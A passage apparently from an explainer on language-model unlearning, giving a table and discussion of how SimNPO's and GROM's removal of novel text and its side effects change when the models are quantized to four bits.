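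| Model | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.6 → 94.5 | 58.3 → 36.2 | 67.0 → 50.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 → 14.1 | 28.9 → 24.5 | 74.5 → 62.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 → 72.5 | 0.0 → 34.0 | 48.3 → 52.4 |
| GROM | 2.4 → 2.9 | 36.9 → 29.4 | 65.6 → 45.1 |

At full precision, SimNPO seemed to have removed all knowledge of the text. When quantized to four bits, the SimNPO model could again recite much of the text and answered questions about it almost as well as the quantized original model. GROM's removal remained effective at four bits, probably because GROM makes larger changes to a few matrices instead of small changes to many.

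Quantization also reversed the comparison of side effects. GROM scored 17 points higher than SimNPO on retained questions at full precision but 7 points lower at four bits, because quantization had undone much of both SimNPO's knowledge removal and its damage. Batorski and colleagues did not run this test on WMDP, and it included only one fine-tuning method, SimNPO. Weight mixing could make removal easier to undo, because it shrinks every weight change and rounding erases smaller changes more easily.
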